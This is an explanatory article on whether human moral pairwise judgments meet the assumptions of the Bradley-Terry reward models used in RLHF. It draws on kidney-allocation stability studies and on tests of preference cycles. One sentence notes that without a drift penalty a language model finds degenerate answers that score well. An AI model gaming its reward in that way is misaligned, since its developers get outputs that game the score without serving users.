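# Intransitivity and order effects in the human moral comparisons used to train reward models

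## What does a reward model assume about human judgments?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer. To build one, developers show people many pairs of outputs and ask them to pick the better one in each pair. The developers fit the model so that its scores reproduce these choices as well as possible, then train the chatbot to earn higher scores. This approach relies on an old assumption from psychology and statistics that a person's choices between pairs reflect a single scale on which every option has a place.

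Moral choices raise some doubt about that idea. Someone who must choose between a patient who has waited longer and a patient who would live longer may have no settled way to weigh waiting time against years of life. Researchers have looked for choices that form a cycle, so that no ranking fits them (intransitivity), and for choices that depend on how and when the options appear (order effects). How much either would matter for a reward model depends on what the fitting procedure requires of the choices.

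### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now only one part of the training a language model receives after its initial training. Much of the rest uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Developers still use RLHF for questions without an answer key, which include most moral questions.

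The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If options A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

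To fit the scores, developers take a language model, add a small output layer that turns its internal state into one number, and adjust the whole to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the scores predict the choices. With $\sigma(z)$ as shorthand for $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the option the person chose leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. The higher loss produces a larger adjustment.

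The developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model against it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the standard objective as the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model tends to find degenerate answers that score well. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where r is the answer's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4, so the final behaviour depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as the order of the answers. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but puts the language model's own probabilities into the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it relies on the same assumptions.

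### Where moral comparisons enter

In a kidney exchange, patients who are medically incompatible with their willing donors swap donors, and an algorithm chooses the matches. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people online which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. These traits give eight profiles and 28 pairs, and every participant judged all 28. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the 8,092 choices and used them in simulations to break ties between matchings that would save the same number of patients. They present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using these scores in a real exchange.

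In that design, the matching algorithm uses the scores directly, so no second model learns from them. But RLHF relies on the same statistical step from choices to scores, which makes the kidney studies relevant to reward models. Later studies describe the patients in more detail. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), each patient had eight features, including number of dependents, years on the waiting list and years of life a transplant would add.

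Driving dilemmas have the same form. Freedman and colleagues mention a self-driving car that must decide in a split second whom to hit, with no time to consult a human, so somebody has to collect the judgments beforehand.

With chatbots, the two options are answers to a question with some ethical content, such as a request for help with something harmful. The moral judgment is harder to isolate here because the answers usually also differ in length, tone and clarity. The judgment also doesn't always come from a person. Rawat describes Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that replaces human labels for harmlessness with an AI system's comparisons, based on a short list of written principles. Human moral judgment then enters mainly through the choice of principles.

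### Three patients and one kidney

Suppose three patients, A, B and C, need a kidney and only one is available. A has waited seven years and would gain ten years of life from the transplant. B has waited four years and would gain fifteen. C has waited one year and would gain twenty.

Ruth decides by waiting time alone. Omar does too, unless one patient would gain at least ten more years than the other, in which case he picks that patient. Lena generally agrees with Ruth but finds A and B too close to decide between, so she picks whichever is on the left of the screen.

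| Left, right | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | A |
| B, A | A | A | B |
| B, C | B | B | B |
| A, C | A | C | A |

Ruth's answers fit the ranking A, B, C. Omar's answers form a cycle, since he picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Lena's choice between A and B changes when the patients swap sides.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with invented counts for three patients, with 100 answers per pair: 63 people choose A over B, 58 choose B over C, and 72 choose A over C. The fitted values of $e^r$ are 1.00 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C, which predict 64%, 59% and 71%. The match is close but inexact because the model has only two free gaps between scores with which to fit three percentages. Under the model, the first two comparisons determine the third. Multiplying odds of 63 to 37 by odds of 58 to 42 gives about 2.35 to 1, or 70% for A over C, while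 the invented count is 72%. A model that places all options on a single scale assumes that the odds multiply in this way for every three options.

### Transitivity

Transitivity means that an option which beats a second one must also beat everything the second one beats: if A ranks above B, and B above C, A has to rank above C. Omar's answers violate it, so no set of scores can represent them. The formula gives A a better than even chance of being chosen over B only if $r_A$ exceeds $r_B$, so his answers would require $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. Fitting scores to his answers alone would make all three equal, as though he had no preference.

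*CurmElo* (Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis, 2021), a paper on ranking objects by forced choice, points out that a numerical scale also needs completeness. This means that for any two options, a person must either prefer one or hold them equal. A survey that offers only two buttons cannot test this, because someone who thinks that no fact settles whether patient A or patient B should get a kidney still has to press one.

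People do not always make the same choice when they compare the same pair again, so researchers usually work with probabilistic versions of transitivity. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they choose A over C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires that they choose A over C at least as often as the smaller of the other two percentages.
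- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of the two.

For the counts above, the thresholds are 50%, 58% and 63%, and the observed 72% exceeds all three. If the preference rates were instead 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C, the weak condition would hold and the other two would fail.

Bradley-Terry implies strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then $r_A - r_B$ and $r_B - r_C$ are both zero or more. The gap between A and C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either. A larger gap always means a higher probability, so A beats C at least as often as the larger of the two percentages. That percentage is at least 50%, so the weak form follows too. The proof doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve, so it applies to every model in which probabilities rise with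 the score difference. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, arrange the models in a nested order, with Bradley-Terry among the narrowest and weak stochastic transitivity the broadest that still imposes any restriction.

Data that violate weak stochastic transitivity rule out the Bradley-Terry model, but data that satisfy it may still violate the model's other requirements. Textbooks on language models tend to overlook such distinctions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the Bradley-Terry assumptions and adds that these often fail in practice. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state without qualification that human preferences exhibit cycles, but they cite a training method designed to handle cycles. Evidence of cycles has to come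 from experiments that distinguish them from chance.

### Antisymmetry

The formula contains a score for each patient but no term for the side of the screen, so the probability of choosing A over B and the probability of choosing B over A sum to one, whichever patient is on the left. This property is called antisymmetry. Rastogi and colleagues contrast it with sport, where "A against B" may mean that A plays at home, so the return match is a different event with its own probability. Lena similarly gives an advantage to the patient on the left.

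The effect of her answers on the data depends on the layout. If A is on the left half the time, her choices split evenly and the fitted model treats A and B as equals, which is perhaps fair. If A is always on the left, she appears to prefer A every time. Freedman and colleagues guarded against this by reversing the positions for half of their participants. This balances a bias across the whole group, but it could not show whether any particular person would have chosen differently in the other layout, since each participant saw each pair in only one.

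### Stable answers and the source of the randomness

Bradley-Terry allows a person to answer the same comparison differently on different occasions, but it assumes that the probability of each answer stays fixed. Someone who picks A 73% of the time must still do so next week, regardless of which cases they judged just before, because the loss treats every comparison as an independent draw. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a test of stability over time, in which people judged the same kidney-allocation comparisons over ten sessions. Ordinary training data cannot be checked this way because, according to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), they typically contain a single comparison for any two answers to a prompt.

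The standard account of the randomness is the random utility model. At the moment of choice, each option has a value with a fixed part and a random part, and the person picks the option with the higher total. The person therefore has a transitive ranking at every moment, but that ranking can change between moments. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the random parts are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such parts has the logistic shape of the formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that if the random parts follow the normal distribution instead, the result is the older Thurstone model.

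Without the independence condition, random utility permits choice patterns that Bradley-Terry rules out. Suppose a person has three equally common moods, with the ranking A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. This person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although the person never holds a cyclic view. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture of rankings their probabilities sum to at most two. For Omar, who gives the same circular answers every time, they sum to three, so no mixture of moods can account for his answers.

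### One scale for everybody

The random part can also stand for differences between people. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) gives each option a public value that everybody shares and a private value that varies from person to person. On this reading, the 63 people who choose A over B and the 37 who choose B over A agree about the patients' underlying worth and differ only in their private values. The formula gives the same result whether all 100 people waver or 63 firmly prefer A and 37 firmly prefer B.

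People's departures from the average moral judgment are often not independent across comparisons. Those who put waiting time first, for example, will depart from it in the same direction in pair after pair, siding with the longer-waiting patient. Suppose the three moods above were instead three people, each with one of the three rankings, which never changes. A would beat B by two votes to one, B would beat C two to one, and C would beat A two to one. This is a group cycle, or Condorcet cycle, and it occurs even though each person's choices are consistent.

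A group cycle can arise even if each person obeys Bradley-Terry exactly. If each of the three people gives the options scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the order of their ranking, the first chooses A over B with probability 73%, the second with 12% and the third with 73%, an average of 53%. By symmetry, the average is also 53% for B over C and for C over A. Pooled percentages therefore cannot show whether anyone's own judgments are circular. Sankaran and colleagues asked 400 people to compare nonsense words, and about half of the four-letter words were involved in at least one break in transitivity. But each rater saw only 50 random pairs from a set of 1,000 words, so the breaks might come from disagreement or too little data as easily as from circular tastes. The researchers do compute a separate score for words that divide the raters.

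In the kidney data, the shared scale hides disagreement. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), a follow-up by the earlier study's first author, considers two healthy 30-year-olds, one who drank rarely and one who drank heavily. Their fitted values of 1.00 and 0.10 imply that about 91% of people would choose the light drinker. An algorithm that ranks patients by those scores chooses the light drinker every time, so the minority view has no effect on the outcome. Rawat points out more generally that a score fitted to pooled choices amounts to a voting rule, though nobody chose it as one.

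### Choice frequencies as a measure of strength

The remaining assumption is that the share of people who choose an option shows how much better it is. Bradley-Terry converts that share into a distance on the scale, so near-unanimity becomes a large gap. But people can agree almost unanimously on a choice that hardly matters. If two patients are identical except that one has waited a week longer, perhaps 99% would choose that patient, and the gap would be 4.6 points. A choice between saving a parent of three and saving a much younger patient might split 60 to 40, for a gap of 0.4. Freedman and colleagues noticed this problem in their own results, where the top profile has more than four times the fitted value of the runner-up. They write that this reflects how rarely people passed over the top profile and does not mean that saving such a patient is four times as important. The problem made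 little difference in their simulations, because the scores only broke ties and their order determined nearly all the results. It could make a large difference in RLHF, where score gaps multiply the odds of an answer.

Using score differences also restricts how the percentages relate to one another. If people prefer option 1 to option 2 more strongly than they prefer 3 to 4, then they must prefer 1 to 3 more strongly than 2 to 4, because the two statements are the same inequality rearranged. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give a simple example that violates this. Four cars do 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort declines in the same order. Buyers always choose the more economical car if it does at least 10 kilometres per litre more, and otherwise tend to choose the more comfortable one. Car 2 therefore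 always beats car 4, but car 1 beats car 3 only seven times in eight, even though car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4. The buyers have a clear ranking and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, yet no set of scores reproduces their choices, whatever curve connects score differences to probabilities.

Shah and colleagues cite several decades of experiments in which strong stochastic transitivity usually held but the exact formulas did not. Those experiments tested ordinary choices, such as gambles, and people may behave differently when deciding who gets a kidney.

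## Do people give the same moral answer twice?

The simplest way to test whether moral choices follow fixed probabilities is to ask the same question again. If someone would pick patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday without learning anything new, a developer who asks only once will record whichever answer the person happens to give that day.

### The same patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues ran two online studies for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers randomised the patients' sides and the order of their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They discarded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, such as by giving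 the kidney to a patient whose life the transplant would shorten by years. They also excluded people who had answered fewer than 300 questions, leaving 19 of 30 participants in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

Their measure, response stability, is the share of presentations on which a person gave their more frequent answer. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin at each of 20 presentations would score about 59% on average, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance.

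Three of the six repeated pairs in the second study were easy, and three were controversial. In one easy pair, both patients would gain ten years of life, but patient B had waited seven years and patient A one, and B could work longer hours afterwards and had a healthier weight. Participants chose B 99.5% of the time. Average stability on the easy pairs ranged from 99.0% to 99.6%. The most evenly divided pair compared a patient who would gain ten years, had waited five and had an elderly dependent with one who would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no dependents. Choices split 53 to 47, and average stability was 86%. On the other two controversial pairs, it was 86% and 88%. Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

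An 86% score overstates how often people give the same answer twice. A person who gives one answer 86% of the time and the other 14% will give matching answers on two occasions with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%.

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with more people in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other in the two easiest repeated pairs, while the features split four against four in the two hardest. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The rate for the whole group may be higher, since people who return for a third session and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who don't.

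### Carelessness, complexity or a close call

Developers tend to read inconsistency as a lack of effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), for example, describes a scheme in which annotators label some items twice and their contract depends on how often the two labels agree. The reasoning is that a fully committed annotator should be consistent over time.

The kidney data don't fit that explanation well. If haste caused the changes, excluding quick answers should raise stability. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, stability was 93.1% across all repeated pairs and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice were slower, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10 for the others. Participants also had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2%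 of the time, so misclicks explain little of the instability. Distracted participants could also have answered slowly, but distraction would presumably affect the easy pairs too, and people almost never changed their answers to those.

Another possible cause is the effort of weighing many features at once. The number of differing features doesn't seem to matter much, since people were 99% stable on one easy pair that differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did. How many features a person actually uses may matter more. Keswani and colleagues found lower stability among people who based their decisions on several features than among those who relied on one or two.

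The best-supported explanation is that people waver when the two patients seem about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, which gives each feature a weight and scores each patient by the weighted sum of their features. On the controversial pairs, stability rose with the gap between the two patients' scores (correlation 0.43). This test is slightly circular because the repeated pairs were among the data used to set the weights, so a person's wavering on a pair could shrink the gap. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights from the other pairs only, and found the same relationship.

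The Bradley-Terry model predicts this kind of wavering when two patients have similar scores. For example, if a person's choices between two patients split 86 to 14, the model puts their scores 1.8 apart. Repeated answers therefore indicate how close the scores are, even if they also produce an occasional cycle by chance. It would be a bigger problem for the model if the probabilities themselves changed from one week to the next.

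### Does the underlying rule change?

Both teams fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for pairs of patients that the person might never have seen. Boerstler and colleagues found that models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with about 74% for models of two different people. They also generated answers from a fixed rule, such as favouring the patient who has waited longer and using other features only to break ties. Models fitted to different batches of those answers made the same prediction for about 88% of pairs. The researchers conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

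That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The artificial rule has no randomness, so a person with constant weights who wavers on close calls would also score below 88%. The method also partly explains why people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The researchers used all of a person's sessions to compare people with one another, but only single sessions to compare people with themselves, and a model fitted to the 60 answers in one session is less precise.

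Keswani and colleagues define model stability in a way that corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{observed}}$ is the share of 10,000 random pairs on which two session models make the same prediction, and $p_{\text{chance}}$ is the share expected if each model guessed at random while choosing the left-hand and right-hand patients as often as it actually does. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. If the weights and noise were constant, there would be no such decline, so this is some evidence of real but small drift.

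The researchers then split the 404 participants at the median of each measure.

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable responses** | 147 | 49 |
| **Unstable responses** | 55 | 153 |

The 147 people with stable responses and stable models used few features and relied increasingly on the most important one. The 49 with stable responses but unstable models simplified in the same way, but from a more complicated starting point. The 55 with unstable responses but stable models kept using many features in much the same way, as people would if they had a settled rule but found the repeated pairs close. Among the 153 with unstable responses and unstable models, the weights on different features changed a lot. These people may have been revising their views, or their answers may have been so noisy that the fitted weights changed anyway.

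These differences affected how well a model could learn from each person. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network with Bradley-Terry scores on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. It made 16 more wrong predictions per hundred for the group that was unstable on both counts than for the group that was stable on both. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer to a pair 14% of the time, even a perfect model will be wrong on that pair 14% of the time.

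The researchers also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. In three of four such tests, errors for the least stable group increased with the number of questions since training. The errors would have stayed level if people had chosen their answers with fixed probabilities. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a smaller difference between the groups, at 0.05, but made more errors than the personal models in every group.

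### Changes of mind

Some of the changes could result from further thought. Rehren (2020) tested this idea in a master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*. He asked people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and judged the same dilemmas again after about one week and two weeks. After exclusions, 241 people remained.

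On average, 14% of judgments crossed the midpoint of the scale between the first and second rounds, and 12% did so between the second and third. As with the pairs of kidney patients, some cases produced far more changes than others. In the first week, 20% of judgments reversed on whether to divert poisonous gas from five workers towards one, but only 6% reversed on whether a surgeon should kill a healthy patient to supply organs to five others. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for the kidney patients because they come from ratings of a single act.

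The changes in people's ratings generally didn't last, whereas a new view reached by thinking the matter over usually should. Rehren used the change in each rating from the first round to the second to predict the change from the second to the third, and found a slope of −0.39. The slope would be zero if changes tended to last and −0.5 if ratings scattered at random around a fixed opinion, so the result is much closer to random scatter. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse their judgments.

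In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, a later post about the published version of the study, Rehren (2022) adds that few of the changes came from participants who said they had changed their mind after more thought or a discussion. He also did not find that people changed their answers because they were more confident the second time. These findings don't completely rule out reflection, because, as he acknowledges in the thesis, a person might change their mind for good reasons one week and change it back for other reasons the next.

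### Instability in chatbot ratings

Annotators who rate chatbots also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated items in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. It reports 44 cases in which the same annotator gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The paper classifies more than half of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning the annotator had no real opinion, and another third as constructed preferences, meaning the annotator formed an opinion on the spot from whatever consideration came to mind. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

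Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such changes don't go equally in both directions. If they did, averaging over many annotators would largely cancel them. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This is a large effect, but inconsistency may not cause it. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so severe raters will tend to look consistent.

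People also change their answers to questions that aren't moral. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared 75 pairs of chatbot answers, mostly on everyday matters, for a second time after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the kidney studies also found that people were least consistent on close calls.

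### Which changes should a model follow?

Keswani and colleagues ask what an AI system should learn from someone whose answers change. It could follow the latest answers, the earlier ones or an average. They argue that it should follow changes that come from reflection or experience and ignore those that come from tiredness or distraction. But both kinds of change can produce the same pattern in the data. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were working out what mattered to them, their later answers are the better guide, but if they were tired and looking for a shortcut, their earlier answers are.

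The researchers can't settle this from choices alone, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons. Those reasons would need checking too. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and those with the most stable responses gave ratings that matched their choices least well. They reported using more features than they apparently did.

Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that some people who change their answers may be indifferent between the two patients. Such a person can choose A one day and B the next without changing their view. The choice still matters to the patients, and a model trained on a single answer would treat an arbitrary pick as a reason to prefer one of them.

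Developers could avoid much of the instability by leaving out close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does something similar by training and testing its model only on strong preferences. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this has a serious drawback for moral questions, because close calls reveal the most about the point at which a person's judgment changes. Nearly everyone agrees about the patient who has waited seven years and is healthier in every other respect. A model needs harder comparisons to learn how many extra years of life would outweigh a longer wait.

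## How can a real preference cycle be told from noise?

People who are unsure about close comparisons will sometimes give circular answers by accident. Suppose Omar and Ruth each compare three patients, A, B and C, in pairs. Omar picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time, so his cycle is real. Ruth ranks the patients A, B, C, but if she misreads the question about A and C and picks C, she gives the same three answers as Omar. A researcher who asks each question only once can't tell which of them has a real cycle.

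### How often chance produces a cycle

Suppose Ruth makes a mistake with probability e on each of the three comparisons, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. She gives Omar's cycle if she gets the first two comparisons right and the third wrong, which has probability (1 − e)²e. She gives the reverse cycle (B over A, C over B, A over C) if she gets the first two wrong and the third right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together:

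$$(1-e)^2e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)\,[(1-e)+e] = e(1-e)$$

A cycle appears 9% of the time when e is 0.1, and 12% of the time when e is 0.14, which is roughly the rate at which people departed from their usual answer on the hardest kidney pairs. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer produces a cycle 25% of the time, which is the maximum. So if a study found cycles in a tenth of its participants, ordinary wavering could explain all of them.

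The number of accidental cycles also grows with the number of options. The eight patient profiles that Freedman and colleagues used contain 56 sets of three, so a person with a consistent ranking and a 10% error rate on every pair would produce about five cycles. In practice, error rates differ between pairs. If A against B and B against C are close calls with an error rate of 14%, while A against C is easy with a rate of 1%, the chance of a cycle in that set falls from 9% to 2.7%. Researchers therefore need an error rate for each pair to predict how many accidental cycles to expect.

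Comparing how often Omar's cycle and its reverse occur doesn't avoid this problem, because mistakes alone can make one more common than the other. Some have tried the comparison on the assumption that accidental cycles would be equally common in both directions. But when e is 0.1, Ruth gives Omar's cycle 8.1% of the time and the reverse 0.9% of the time, because the first takes one mistake and the second takes two.

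The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far someone is from having a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, the person has one cycle. If it is preferring 0 to 101, the person has 100 cycles, one for each number in between.

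### Tversky's gambles

The most influential evidence for real cycles comes from an experiment in the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which used five gambles. Gamble a offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00, gamble b offered 8 in 24 of winning $4.75, and so on down to gamble e, with 11 in 24 of winning $4.00. The cards gave the payoffs as numbers but showed the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences and choose the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles, but to go by probability when comparing a with e. He called such a rule a lexicographic semiorder. Omar's rule has the same form, since he ignores differences in years of life until they reach ten.

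Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and kept the eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. They judged every pair of five gambles, a to e, 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. The majority choices of six students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test.

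None of the students seemed to know their choices were circular. One described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had predicted, but when asked whether it could lead to circular choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again kept only the students who showed the pattern in a first session, 15 of 36, and adjusted the applicants' profiles to each student's threshold. About 31% of the sets of three were circular, compared with the 20% he would have expected if majority preferences were transitive and choices varied by chance. One student who saw his own cycle said he must have made a mistake, and then called the rule that produced it reasonable.

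Tversky tested whether reliable cycles could be produced at all. Selecting participants suited that question, but it provides little evidence of how common cycles are. The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a further group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original set, but only 6 did when he made the steps in probability larger.

A later reanalysis weakened Tversky's statistical evidence for intransitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and the transitive pattern closest to circular data lies at the edge of what they allow, with some choice probabilities at exactly 50%. The standard reference table for his test doesn't apply there. Iverson and Falmagne redid the analysis in 1985 with the correct table and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that nevertheless cited Tversky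 as having shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

Tversky also pointed out that all the violations went in the direction he had predicted, whereas random ones should have gone both ways. But accidental cycles mostly go one way too, as Ruth's do.

### Rankings that change from day to day

Regenwetter and colleagues raise a deeper objection that would apply even if chance could not explain the violations. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week at one of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She always picks whichever of the two places on offer is nearer to where she is teaching. She teaches in a different building each day, and each building gives a different ranking of the places by distance.

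| Ranking that day | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Majority** | **A, 2 to 1** | **B, 2 to 1** | **C, 2 to 1** |

Like the person with three equally common moods, she violates weak stochastic transitivity even though her preference is never circular on any one day. A test based on majorities treats the option she chooses most often in each pair as the one she prefers. This makes sense if she has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, but not if her ranking changes.

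The alternative test asks whether any mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. As with the moods, the probabilities of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can then sum to at most two. Since the probability of C over A is one minus that of A over C, the same limit can be written as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

This is the triangle inequality, and it must hold however the letters are assigned to the three options. For the professor, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the most the inequality allows, so she passes. For Omar it is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so he fails. Passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other. A second professor in the paper chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but his sum is 1.1. If he followed a ranking each day, C could beat A only on days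 when B beat A or C beat B. Each of those happens on 10% of days, so C should beat A on at most 20% of days, but it does so on 30%.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequality to Tversky's data with a test that properly accounts for the edges of the region it allows. The student who chose a over e only 15% of the time also chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%. Adding the last two rates and subtracting the first gives 1.15, which is above the limit of 1, but with 20 answers per pair an excess this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34). Six of the eight students exceeded the limit at least once, but only one did so significantly.

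They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the inequality significantly. At the usual 5% level, false alarms alone would produce about three. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence for cycles. However, both violations came from the same person, and two false alarms would more likely have come from different people.

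The researchers also checked whether their test could detect violations. They drew 1,000 patterns at random from outside the region that rankings allow, simulated a participant for each, and rejected transitivity for 77% of them. This suggests that the test can detect large departures, but it is weaker evidence that the test would detect a person who has a real cycle some of the time, because that person's percentages may lie well inside the region.

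### Estimating error from repeated questions

The triangle inequality allows for changing rankings but not for slips. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that the test can fail a person whose preferences are transitive and pass one whose preferences often are not. Someone who always ranks the options A, B, C but slips on 10% of answers to the first two pairs and 30% of answers to the third will choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. These are the second professor's percentages, and they fail the test only because of the slips. Someone who holds Omar's cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time and the ranking A, B, C the rest of the time will choose A over B, B over C and A over C two-thirds of the time each. These percentages satisfy both tests, although the person is intransitive two-thirds of the time.

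Percentages for single pairs can't separate such cases because they discard information about which answers a person gave together. Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses that information. The researcher asks every question twice within a short session, with other questions in between, and assumes that the person's true preferences stay the same for that long. Any change of answer within the session must then be an error. A person changes their answer if they err on exactly one of the two occasions, so the share of changed answers is

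$$e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e)$$

If 18% of answers to a question change within a session, the error rate e is 0.1. Researchers can estimate e separately for each pair this way, without assuming that anyone's preferences are transitive.

The second step is to look for people who give the same cycle twice. With a 10% error rate on every pair, Ruth would give one particular cycle on both occasions less than 1% of the time. Omar, with the same error rate, would give his cycle both times if he made no errors in his six answers, which has probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. The full model fits the frequencies of all 64 combinations of first and second answers to estimate how much of the time people hold each of the six rankings and the two cycles. The test for transitivity is whether the share for the cycles could be zero.

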